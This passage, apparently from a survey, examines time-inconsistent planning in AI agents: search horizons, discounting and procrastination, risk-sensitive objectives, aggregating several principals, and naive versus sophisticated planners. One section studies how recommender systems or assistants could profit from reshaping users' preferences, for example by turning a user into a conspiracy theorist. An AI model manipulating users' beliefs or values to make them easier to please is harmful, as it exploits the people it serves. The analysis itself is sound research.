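Tree search shows a similar pattern even with a perfect simulator, because the program can only sample some of the possible futures. On RockSample, a standard test problem, Jiang and colleagues gave a planner 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

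Later work has refined these results. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best horizon is also longer when the agent starts with more accurate prior knowledge. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, report that a shorter horizon may be especially useful to agents that cannot see the whole state. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the horizon vary by state, so their program plans further ahead where its model has proved reliable. It learned more efficiently than the baselines.

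The effect can be large with learned models of simulated robots. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the window on four control tasks without retraining the model. The best window was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with the original six-step window, and planning took more than three times as long. The official version of TD-MPC2, a widely used planner of this kind, looks only three steps ahead and relies on a learned terminal value for the rest.

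A model's one-step accuracy does not reliably indicate how well a program can plan with it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task, and the version with the best one-step predictions was the worst for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much history they took as input, so prediction accuracy may not explain the difference in planning performance.

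### How often planners delay forever

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues looked for endless delay in a working planner. Their agent knew its environment exactly and replanned by tree search at every step. It could take a reward of 4 at any time, or give that up for six steps in a row to earn 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always pursuing the large one earned 33,000. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

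With exponential discounting, the agent took the small reward at γ up to 0.4 and pursued the large one at 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it wavered, probably because of errors in the search, but it never acted inconsistently by the paper's test. With power discounting, whose horizon grows with the agent's age, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two, and finally pursued only the large one. It earned 15,412 and was also consistent.

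With hyperbolic discounting at κ = 1.8, one of 11 values tested from 1 to 3, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one. It made this plan 200 times and never set off. At the other ten values, it was consistent.

This experiment shows that a replanning program can procrastinate indefinitely, but "one value in eleven" is not a reliable estimate of how easily this happens. The agent was short-sighted at low κ and far-sighted at high κ, although a higher κ should make it more impatient. By the paper's formula, an agent that planned exactly over the same ten steps would pursue the large reward at every κ tested, but at a κ of about 8 or higher it would delay endlessly. At κ = 10, for example, waiting one step gains 4 and lowers the discounted value of the large reward only from 19.6 to 16.4. The power-discounting agent should also have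 pursued the large reward from the start. Something other than the stated weights, perhaps the tree search or the code, must have influenced the results.

There is little evidence from practical systems. Lattimore and Hutter remark, without data, that serious inconsistency "seems rare" in game-playing programs, and suggest that few games have rewards like those in their stopping problem. Delay can go on forever only if the opportunity stays open and waiting looks worthwhile each time. An opponent's moves, penalties for waiting or an expiring offer would usually prevent that, as would discounting exponentially within the window. The experiments with different window lengths don't settle the question, because they measure rewards, and a planner that keeps postponing an action earns the same as one that never planned to take it. Lamont and colleagues compare each action with the previous plan,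 which can tell the two apart, although a planner that relies on random sampling will sometimes depart from its plan by chance.

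## Inconsistency that comes from risk, several principals or changing rewards

Lattimore and Hutter's condition on the discount weights applies to agents that maximise the expected sum of rewards from a single, fixed reward function. An agent can satisfy that condition, or not discount at all, and still abandon its plans because it is risk-averse, serves several people or has its reward function replaced.

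### Risk judged from the start

Suppose a trader flips a coin for 4 or nothing and can then collect another 2 for free. The trader scores each plan by its mean total minus 0.4 times the variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

| Plan | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always collect the 2 | 2 or 6 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Collect only after losing the flip | 2 or 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
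| Collect only after winning the flip | 0 or 6 | 3 | 9 | −0.6 |
| Never collect | 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

The best plan is to turn down a certain gain of 2 after a win, because this brings the two possible totals closer together. But a trader who has just won, and who applies the same formula to the remaining choice, prefers a certain 2 to a certain 0 and takes the money. The result of the coin flip doesn't justify the change, since the plan already covered both results.

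Using variance to measure risk is part of the reason an agent can turn down free money. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) compares two controllers across four equally likely cases. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. A robot that minimises mean plus variance picks the second (3.44 against 3.75), even though its cost is higher in one case and the same in the others.

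Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) avoids this fault. It averages the worst fraction α of outcomes, so an agent with α = 0.1 considers only the average of its worst 10%. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows that such an agent can still break its plan. At the start, the agent can go right, which gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B. At B, it can go right for a certain reward of 0, or left for a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

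At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those that pass through B. Going left at B averages 0.7 and going right averages 0, so the agent plans to go left. Once it reaches B, it looks at the worst 10% of what can happen from there. That is −2 for going left, so the agent goes right.

Risk assessments made at different times can conflict even when an agent has no choices to make. Suppose an operator lets a robot proceed only if its average loss in the worst two thirds of cases is at most zero. The robot is equally likely to reach a state where the loss is 0 or a state where it is 10 with probability 1/3 and −10 otherwise. Both states pass the test. When assessed from the start, however, the worst two thirds are the cases with a loss of 10 or 0, which average 2.5, so the operator would cancel a job that is certain to pass the same test later.

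### Why these objectives do not break into steps

Backward induction chooses the best continuation in each state without considering the other branches or the rewards already received. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, derive two properties that an objective needs for this to work:

- Independence: if the agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing both in the same proportion with a third gamble does not reverse the preference.
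- Translation: adding the same amount to every outcome does not reverse it either.

CVaR and mean-variance pass the translation test but violate independence. At B, the certain 0 ranks above the gamble, but when each is combined with a 90% chance of 2, the gamble ranks higher.

For tasks with a fixed end and no discounting, Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous objectives with both properties are the expected total and the exponential utility

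(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)],

or objectives that rank policies the same way. A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse. The exponential works because rewards already received multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor inside the average, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

With exponential discounting, even this objective needs a different λ at every step. Seen from the start, later gambles are shrunk by discounting, so the original plan treats them almost as if only their averages mattered. An agent that replans at each step with the original λ is more cautious about those gambles, so it may depart from the plan.

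### Carrying the accumulated reward

The usual fix is to add the accumulated reward to the state, so that the trader's policy can distinguish having won 4 from having won nothing. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) showed that policies that use the history can do better by this criterion. In the example, no policy that ignores the result of the flip scores more than 2.4, even if it randomises.

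Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, turn this idea into a general method for tasks with a fixed end. The average squared distance of the total reward from a number y is smallest when y is the mean, where it equals the variance. For a fixed y, the agent maximises the expected value of its total reward minus λ times the squared distance of that total from y. It subtracts each reward from y as it goes, and the penalty at the end is λ times the square of the remainder. With this remainder included in the state, ordinary backward induction solves the problem for each y, and an outer search finds the best y. Xia and Yu prove that a deterministic policy of this form is optimal among all policies, including randomised ones that use the full history.

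The best y for the trader is 3. After a win, the remainder is −1. Collecting 2 more would then give a score of 2 − 0.4 × 3² = −1.6, while refusing would give −0.4, so the trader refuses, as planned.

Finding y is harder. Xia and Yu's algorithm alternates between computing the best policy for a given y and resetting y to that policy's mean, which guarantees only a local optimum. If the trader starts with "always collect", y is set to that policy's mean of 4. The same policy is still the best one for that y, so the search stops at 2.4 and misses 2.6. Xia and Yu give a condition that rules out such failures and show that a standard portfolio problem meets it. In their inventory experiments, the algorithm found only local optima.

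CVaR allows a similar treatment, because it equals the maximum over z of

z − E[max(z − total reward, 0)]/α.

The agent fixes a threshold z and tracks how far its accumulated reward is from z. In Gagne and Dayan's example, z can be 1. At B, going left falls short of 1 by 0.3 on average and going right falls short by 1, so the agent goes left as planned. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends the method to mixtures of CVaR at several levels, though the outer search is then over functions instead of a single number.

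This repair requires more computation, since the accumulated reward can take many values. It also means that the agent's later behaviour no longer matches its stated attitude to risk. At B it accepts a 10% chance of −2, which would seem reckless to an observer who knew only that it guards against its worst 10%.

Some researchers have instead put the current risk level in the state, which is convenient because the level always lies between 0 and 1. In Gagne and Dayan's example, it rises from 0.1 to 1 at B, so the agent compares plain averages there. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the popular algorithm of this kind can choose the wrong policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. CVaR can be pictured as a game in which an opponent sees the agent's policy and then shifts probability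 toward the outcomes that are worst for the agent. The algorithm lets the agent choose its later actions after seeing this shift, so it overestimates what the agent can achieve. It still evaluates a fixed policy correctly, which may be why the error went unnoticed for years.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a small problem in which no policy based on the state and risk level is optimal for every starting risk level. To be optimal from starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same current risk level.

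### Nested risk measures

The alternative is to change the objective so that it can be broken into steps. A nested risk measure applies CVaR to the last step, then to the resulting values one step earlier, and so on to the start. This makes the agent time-consistent, and its policy needs only the ordinary state and, if the task has a fixed end, the number of steps left. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* recommends this approach for robots, but notes that the resulting number is harder to interpret than the risk of the total cost.

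Nesting can also make the agent extremely cautious. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that, with α at 0.5, the agent assumes the worst half of transitions at every step. Over ten steps, this can mean planning for the worst 1 in 1,024 cases. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that going right at the start leads to a loss of 5 if four one-in-ten events happen in a row. The nested agent carries this loss back to the start and chooses a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5.

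Gagne and Dayan also compared three agents in a simulated grid. The reward is 3 for reaching the goal on the right, −2 for quitting on the left and −15 for falling into lava at the bottom. Moves to the right are twice as likely to knock the agent downwards. With α at 0.18, the agent that kept to its original assessment headed for the goal from every position. The agent that applied α afresh at each step set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped, and the nested agent quit at once. Gagne and Dayan computed the first agent's policy with a method that Hau and colleagues later found to be unreliable, so that policy may not be exactly optimal, but the other two results are unaffected.

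People may be risk-averse in this way too. In data from 792 people who made repeated two-step choices, a CVaR model fitted about 40% of them better than a model based on averages. The task was too simple to show which version of CVaR they used or whether they would break their plans.

### Averaging people who differ in patience

An agent that acts for several people, its principals, can be inconsistent even if each of them is consistent. Suppose two people discount exponentially, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and the agent averages their valuations. It can get them a shared reward of 1 now or 1.3 at the next step. The average weight on the next step is 0.7, so waiting is worth 0.91 and the agent takes the 1. If the same choice is ten steps away, waiting is worth 0.204 and taking the 1 is worth 0.175, so the agent plans to wait. When the tenth step arrives, it averages their valuations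 again and takes the 1. Either person alone would stick to one choice at both times, with the patient person waiting and the impatient person taking the 1.

This happens because the impatient person hardly cares about distant rewards. Ten steps ahead, the patient person's weight is 0.349 and the impatient person's is 0.001, so the average depends almost entirely on the patient person. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) cites a proof by Jackson and Yariv that averaging exponential discounters with different factors always produces this bias towards the present.

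An agent that doesn't know its hazard rate averages discount factors in the same way, but it has a reason to become more patient as it survives, because survival is evidence that the rate is low. When the average is over different people's discount factors, nothing that happens in ten steps is evidence that the patient person's wishes should count for more.

### Pitis's theorem

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which such an average fails badly. An agent can work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 per step, discounted at γ = 0.5, working earns 0.3 per step, discounted at γ = 0.9, and the agent adds the two values. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, playing once and then working forever 3.20, and playing twice first 3.18. The agent therefore plays now and plans to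 work from the next step on. It faces the same values at every step, so it plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest of the four values.

He then asks whether any other way of combining the objectives would avoid this, and sets out four axioms:

1. The preferences of each individual and of the group satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.
2. They are dynamically consistent. The agent prefers "action a, then policy Π" to "action a, then policy Ω" exactly when it would prefer Π to Ω after taking a.
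3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
4. The method works for any set of individual preferences, and every individual's preferences can make a difference.

No group preference that ignores history satisfies all four if the individuals' discount factors can differ (given at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two). By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, axioms 1 and 3 force the group's value to be a weighted sum of individual values, with the same weights everywhere. Axioms 1 and 2 force it to obey a Bellman equation with some discount factor γ_G. Now compare two policies that start with the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in their value to each person after that action. For two people with weights w₁ and w₂, the two requirements together give

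w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_G(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

γ_G must equal γ₁ when the second person is indifferent, because D₂ is then 0, and it must equal γ₂ when the first person is indifferent. Both can hold only if the two people are equally patient.

The remedy is to let the weights depend on history: after every step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor. This adds only one number per person to the agent's state. In the work and play example, equal weights of 1 become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after the first step. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* reaches the same rule for a group that saves and consumes together.

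### Whether the drift is fair

If the two people in the earlier example begin with equal weights, the rule soon hands the decision to the more patient one.

| Steps since the start | Patient person's share of the weight | Value of 1.3 at the next step | Choice between that and 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.91 | take 1 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.98 | take 1 |
| 2 | 76% | 1.05 | wait |
| 5 | 95% | 1.14 | wait |
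| 10 | 99.7% | 1.17 | wait |

One defence of this drift is that both people count equally at the start, and the impatient one gives up influence only over later dates, which they barely care about at that point. If the reward can be divided, they may even welcome trading later rewards for earlier ones. In *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, the shifting weights come from an efficient division of consumption, in which impatient members get relatively more early on and patient members get relatively more later.

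That defence relies on the impatient person's view at the start. By the tenth step, they care about that step as much as anyone does, but their preferences get only 0.3% of the weight. If the agent chooses one thing for everybody, such as the temperature of a shared house, it also cannot compensate them with earlier consumption. The objection is stronger if the people affected later took no part in setting the weights. Pitis calls the problem a "first period dictatorship" and argues that a generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences forever.

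He suggests two compromises. The agent can reset the weights every N steps or blend them at every step, giving a share η to the updated weights and 1 − η to fresh ones. He tried blending on a version of the work and play problem in which the agent gradually comes to value one break every ten steps.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first step's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |
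| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 2.635 |

With η at 0.98, later preferences eventually prevail, but the first planner loses almost nothing because it also discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.9, rewards more than 50 steps away have less than 1% of the weight of immediate ones. A first planner that gave more weight to distant rewards would lose more.

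### When the reward function changes

When rewards change on a known schedule, an agent only has to include the time in its state to plan for them consistently. Replacing the objective, as with the reprogrammed can-collecting robot, makes the agent drop its plan. AI assistants face a harder case, in which the user's preferences change, possibly because of the assistant itself.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant keeps to its plan and overrides what she wants now if it serves her original wishes, but abandons the plan if it serves her current ones.

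Carroll and colleagues model a person's changes of mind with a Markov decision process whose state includes an extra variable θ. This variable represents the person's state of mind, which determines how the person scores each step. Including θ lets the agent predict changes of mind, but does not determine which θ should score a given step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question and find a flaw in each. The table gives five of the answers.

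| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to turn the person into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the start | The agent may hold the person to preferences they would have outgrown |
| The person's at the end | The agent may change the person by any means |
| The one the person would have had without the agent | The agent cannot help the person to develop better preferences |
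| Every possible one, each of which must prefer the agent's policy to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Suppose a recommender system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first conspiracy recommendation at −100, but once converted he scores each further one at 100. A system that adds up his scores at each moment gains from converting him if it counts at least three steps. A system that uses only his initial judgement would not convert him, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would act to keep him one. Asking him again later might not help, because he would endorse whatever views he held by then.

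An assistant that acts on a person's initial judgement can even push them away from that judgement. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, though he is unhappy at every later step.

Changing the agent's horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems in which one irreversible influence is possible. They prove that an agent scored moment by moment will exert this influence if its horizon is long enough and the influence raises the best achievable average score. But a short horizon can encourage influence too. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks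 further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Assistants that remember their users make these problems more pressing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an agent with memory can keep adapting as a user's values change, but may also acquire a hidden incentive to make those values more predictable. The better it fits the user, the more the user is likely to trust it, which gives it more influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers measure how an assistant changes its users' preferences over time and limit that influence, instead of only checking whether it satisfies their current preferences. Someone would still have to decide which changes are acceptable, and Bob would judge that differently before and after his conversion.

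## How an agent can act when its future selves will disagree

An agent that will later want to abandon its plan can ignore the disagreement, plan around it or overrule it. Lattimore and Hutter give a three-step example in which each response leads to a different outcome. At the first step, the agent can collect a reward of 4 and stop, or collect 1 and continue. If it continues, it can collect 3 at the second step and stop, or collect 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. At the first step, it weights the rewards from the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights the remaining two by 3 and 1.

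Economists model such an agent as a series of selves, each of which makes one decision. The table shows what each course of action is worth to the two selves. The second self counts only the rewards still to come.

| Course of action | Rewards | Worth to the first self | Worth to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then take 1 and wait for 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

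A naive planner continues, aiming for the plan worth 9. At the second step it recalculates, takes the 3, and ends up with a stream worth 5 by its original weights, less than the 8 it could have had by stopping. A sophisticated planner works out at the start that its second self would take the 3. Continuing is therefore worth only 5, so it stops for 8. A resolute planner continues, waits as planned, and gets 9.

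Skalse and Abate (2025) define these policies formally in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*. A resolute policy is best at every history by the weights of the starting date. A naive policy always takes the first step of some plan that is best by the current weights. A sophisticated policy takes the action that is best by the current weights, given that the same policy will choose all later actions. With exponential discounting, the three definitions are equivalent. With other weights that depend only on delay, naive and sophisticated planners can still use a stationary policy in any task that is sure to end, but a resolute planner, like the agent with anchored weights, may need to know the date.

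### An equilibrium among selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat the selves as players in a game. Each player chooses the action for one step and scores the rewards by its own weights. The sophisticated solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy where, at every history, the self that acts there cannot do better by its own weights if it alone deviates.

The condition also covers histories that never occur. In the example, the equilibrium policy is to stop at the first step and, if the agent reaches the second step anyway, to take the 3. The agent never uses the second instruction, but it is why stopping is best for the first self. The resolute plan is not an equilibrium, because the second self can raise its total from 6 to 9 by departing from it.

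If the task has a last step, a modified form of backward induction finds an equilibrium. Each earlier self predicts the rewards that later selves will bring about and values them using its own weights. It can't reuse a later self's value for a state, as the ordinary method does, because the two selves weigh the same rewards differently.

The equilibrium behaviour can differ from that of any agent with one fixed set of weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove this by comparing the environment above with one where the reward at the second step is 1 instead of 3. In the new environment, the second self prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 6 and finishing only 3. Continuing is then worth 9 to the first self, so the agent continues. Lowering a reward that lies beyond the first choice has made the agent more willing to continue. An agent with fixed weights could not respond this way, ties aside,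 because lowering a reward never raises the value of its best way to continue.

They also prove that an equilibrium exists when the task never ends, provided that the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step and that rewards in the far future count for almost nothing. The proof cuts the environment off after n steps by setting all later rewards to zero. Each of these shorter games has an equilibrium, but the equilibria need not converge as n grows. Because there are only finitely many ways to act at the first step, infinitely many of these equilibria share the same first step. Infinitely many of those also share the same second step, and so on. The policy assembled from these shared steps is an equilibrium of the endless game. If some self could gain by departing from it, that self could also gain by departing from the equilibrium of a shorter game with n large enough,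 because the missing rewards would be worth too little to matter, and this would contradict its being an equilibrium.

There can be more than one equilibrium. The stopping problem with its two-step window and rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has exactly two. If the next self is going to stop, the present one does better to wait for the higher reward. If the next self is going to wait, the only reward in the present one's window is its own, so it stops. Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate. In one equilibrium, the selves at odd steps stop and the agent collects 1/2 at once. In the other, the selves at even steps stop and the agent collects 2/3 at the second step. Both are better than the outcome for a naive planner, which never collects anything.

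The same environment shows why the existence proof cannot simply take a limit as the horizon grows. If the rewards end after n steps, the self at step n stops, the one before it waits, and the choices keep alternating back to the first step. The first self therefore stops if n is odd and waits if n is even, so its choice does not converge as n increases.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that because the first self moves first, it could choose the equilibrium it prefers and wait for 2/3. But that works only if the second self expects the third to wait, and the definition of an equilibrium does not specify how the selves come to share such expectations. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

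### Computing the equilibrium

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies selves that each discount exponentially, but with different discount factors. In one example, the first self has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later ones have 0.8. The first self would like to stay in its current state, but it knows that its more patient successor would move to a state that gives no reward at first. It therefore takes an immediate reward of 4 and moves to a state that gives 3 per step forever.

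If the discount factors converge over time, the same stationary policy is usually best for every self from some date T on. The exception is when two different policies are equally good under the limiting discount factor. Backward induction then finds the actions for the steps before T. This takes on the order of T² passes through the states, because each of the T earlier selves has to evaluate the predicted future using its own discount factor.

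This is fast if T is small, but a short problem description can contain an enormous T. The paper proves that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the length of the description. This holds even if the discount factor changes only once, dropping to zero after date T. In the task used for the proof, the selves before the drop face an ordinary problem with a deadline at T. The difficulty therefore comes from how far away the change is, and a consistent agent with an equally distant deadline would face it too. An approximate equilibrium is enough if selves depart from the policy only when they would gain more than some small amount, and the time to compute one depends mainly on how soon the discount factors almost stop changing.

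When decisions are continuous in time, the usual definition of equilibrium would admit every policy, because a self that controls only an instant cannot affect the outcome and so never gains by departing. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, let each self control a short interval and then shrink the interval to zero. A policy is an equilibrium if, in this limit, no self gains from a departure, with the gain measured per unit of time. The equilibrium satisfies an equation like Bellman's, with an extra term that depends on the whole future path. They state only that solutions exist close to the final date.

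Ekeland and Lazrak also warn that in discrete time, games about consumption and saving typically have no equilibrium. A slight change in what one self saves can make a later self's choice jump, and an earlier self may then have no best amount to save. This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem because the theorem allows only finitely many actions at each step.

Foreseeing the disagreement sometimes doesn't change what an agent does. Ekeland and Lazrak find that in their savings model, the naive policy is an equilibrium if utility is the logarithm of consumption. The spendthrift with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, who starts by consuming 60 of 110 units, has this utility function. A sophisticated consumer with the same weights knows that tomorrow's self will consume two thirds of what is left. Saving more or less today would not change that share, so the sophisticated consumer also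 starts by consuming 60.

### What naivety can cost

In the three-step example, naivety lowers the first self's total from 8 to 5. To find out how much harm naivety can do in general, Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a task as a graph whose nodes are stages of progress and whose links are actions with costs. The agent has to get from the start to the goal. It counts the cost of its next action in full and multiplies all later costs by β, a number below 1. After each action, the agent recalculates the lowest-cost route by the same rule. This rule is a simple form of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present.

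In one of their examples, β is 1/2 and there are three routes.

| Route | Costs of the three actions | Real total | Total as judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a and b | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Through c and d | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Through c and e | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The naive agent goes to c, planning to continue through d. At c, the rest of that route appears to cost 8 + 4 = 12 and the route through e only 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent switches, for a total cost of 26. A sophisticated agent would foresee the switch but still go to c, because even with the switch that choice appears at the start to cost 17, compared with 18 for the alternative. A resolute agent would keep to its first plan, for a total cost of 24. None of them takes the cheapest route, because each relies on the biased judgement made at the start.

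Procrastination can make the loss much larger. Suppose a chore costs 1 today, its cost grows by a factor of 1.5 with each day of delay, waiting itself has no cost, and β is again 1/2. Doing the chore tomorrow always appears to cost 0.75 times as much as doing it today, so the naive agent puts it off until the deadline. Its cost is then 57.7 if the deadline is ten days away and 3,325 if it is twenty days away. Kleinberg and Oren use this kind of example to show that the cost ratio, the agent's real cost divided by the lowest possible cost, can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

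They also prove that losses on this scale occur only in graphs that contain a large "fan" like the graph of the chore, which is a chain of postponements with a direct exit to the goal from every link. If the cost ratio of a large graph is exponential in the number of nodes, then the graph contains a fan whose size is a fixed fraction of the graph's, once groups of connected nodes are merged. This is because an agent with β at 1/2 never moves to a node from which the lowest-cost path to the goal costs more than twice as much as before. To get exponentially far from the goal, it has to pass through many levels of distance, and at each level it leaves behind a lower-cost exit. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) gives the exact limit: if a graph contains no fan with k links in its chain, the cost ratio is at most (1/β)^(k − 2). With β at 1/2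 and no fan of five links, the agent's cost is at most eight times the minimum.

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

A sophisticated agent in the same kind of graph never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, however large the graph is. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove this by working back from the goal. Let b = 1/β. The agent scores each option as b times the cost of its next action plus the later costs, and picks the option with the lowest score. Suppose the lowest-cost route starts with an action of cost c and then costs D, and the bound already holds from the next node on. If the agent took that action, it would incur at most bD afterwards, so this option's score is at most bc + bD. The option it picks scores no higher, and an option's real cost is at most its score, so the agent incurs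 at most b(c + D) in total.

With the ten-day chore, the sophisticated agent reasons back from the deadline. On day 9 it would wait, because the chore seems to take less effort on day 10. On day 8 it would act, because waiting would delay the chore by two days and multiply the effort by 2.25, and even half of that is more than the effort of acting now. Waiting and acting alternate in this way back to day 0, when the agent does the chore with an effort of 1. With an eleven-day deadline, it would wait one day and the effort would be 1.5.

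The ranking of naive and sophisticated agents reverses when the agent collects rewards. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small fraction. Suppose a prize is worth 1 today and grows by half each day until day 10, and the agent can cash it in once. If the agent gives future rewards half weight, it would take the prize on day 9, because 38.4 now is worth more to it than half of 57.7 tomorrow. A sophisticated agent foresees this on day 8, so it compares the day 8 prize only with the day 9 one and prefers to take it on day 8. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so it takes the prize on day 0. The naive agent expects to wait until day 10, so it doesn't take the prize until day 9.

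| Planner | Cost of the chore | Value of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 57.7 |
| Naive | 57.7 | 38.4 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 1 |
| Resolute | 1.5 | 57.7 |

An agent that expects to keep delaying is more alarmed by delay, but if it expects to give in to temptation later, it sees no point in holding out now. Even among tasks that have costs but no rewards, Kleinberg and colleagues found some in which the sophisticated agent incurs almost b times the naive agent's total cost, because it takes a high-cost detour to avoid a later lapse that would have added little.

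Sophistication also requires accurate self-knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues consider agents that know they are biased but misjudge how much. If an agent's bias is b but it believes the bias is a larger value, b′, its total cost is at most b′ times the lowest possible. An agent that underestimates its bias even slightly can, in the worst case, incur a cost exponentially higher than the lowest possible, as a fully naive agent can. They cite a survey of the evidence by the economist Stefano DellaVigna, according to which most people underestimate their bias.

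### Bias that varies, and ties

A fixed bias makes the naive agent either act at once or procrastinate to the end, which is rarely how people behave. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) model an agent whose bias is drawn at random each day. In their homework example, the effort an assignment takes doubles daily. Each day there is a one-in-three chance that the student is unbiased and does it. Otherwise the student weighs present effort three times as heavily and waits. With ten days available, the expected effort is about 26 times that of starting on the first day, compared with 512 times for a student who is always biased. It still grows exponentially with the number of days, because the effort doubles each day while the chance that the assignment is still undone falls by only a third.

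Over n days, the expected cost ratio is at most 1 + z + z² + … + zⁿ⁻¹, where z is the maximum over all x of x times the probability that the day's bias exceeds x. The ratio stays below a constant if z is less than 1 but can grow exponentially with n if z is more than 1. A bias spread evenly between 1 and 3 gives z = 1.125, so even this moderate bias allows exponential growth.

How much a biased agent wastes also depends on the task. In some tasks, the agent can lose progress but never falls below where it started, like a runner who loses fitness by skipping training. In these tasks, the agent spends at most n times as much effort or money as necessary over n days, whatever its bias. If no action ever moves the agent further from the goal, this multiple stays below a constant as long as the bias is close enough to 1 often enough. An example is a skier who rents skis every weekend and could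 buy a pair at any time for the same price. But with a constant bias of 3, this skier may rent all season.

How an agent breaks ties can matter as much as its present bias. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) describes a reviewer who has to spend 6 hours on reviews by Friday and can put them off each day by wasting 3 hours on something else. With β at 1/2, both options appear to take 6 hours on every day from Monday to Thursday. The reviewer spends 6 hours in total if they always break ties in favour of work, 18 if they never do, and 8.8 on average if they toss a coin each day. In larger graphs, tie-breaking can change an agent's total effort exponentially, so the worst case for a naive agent may be a poor guide to the typical case. The paper also shows that the average effort under random tie-breaking is easy to compute, but the probability of staying within a given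 limit generally is not.

### Which planner is rational

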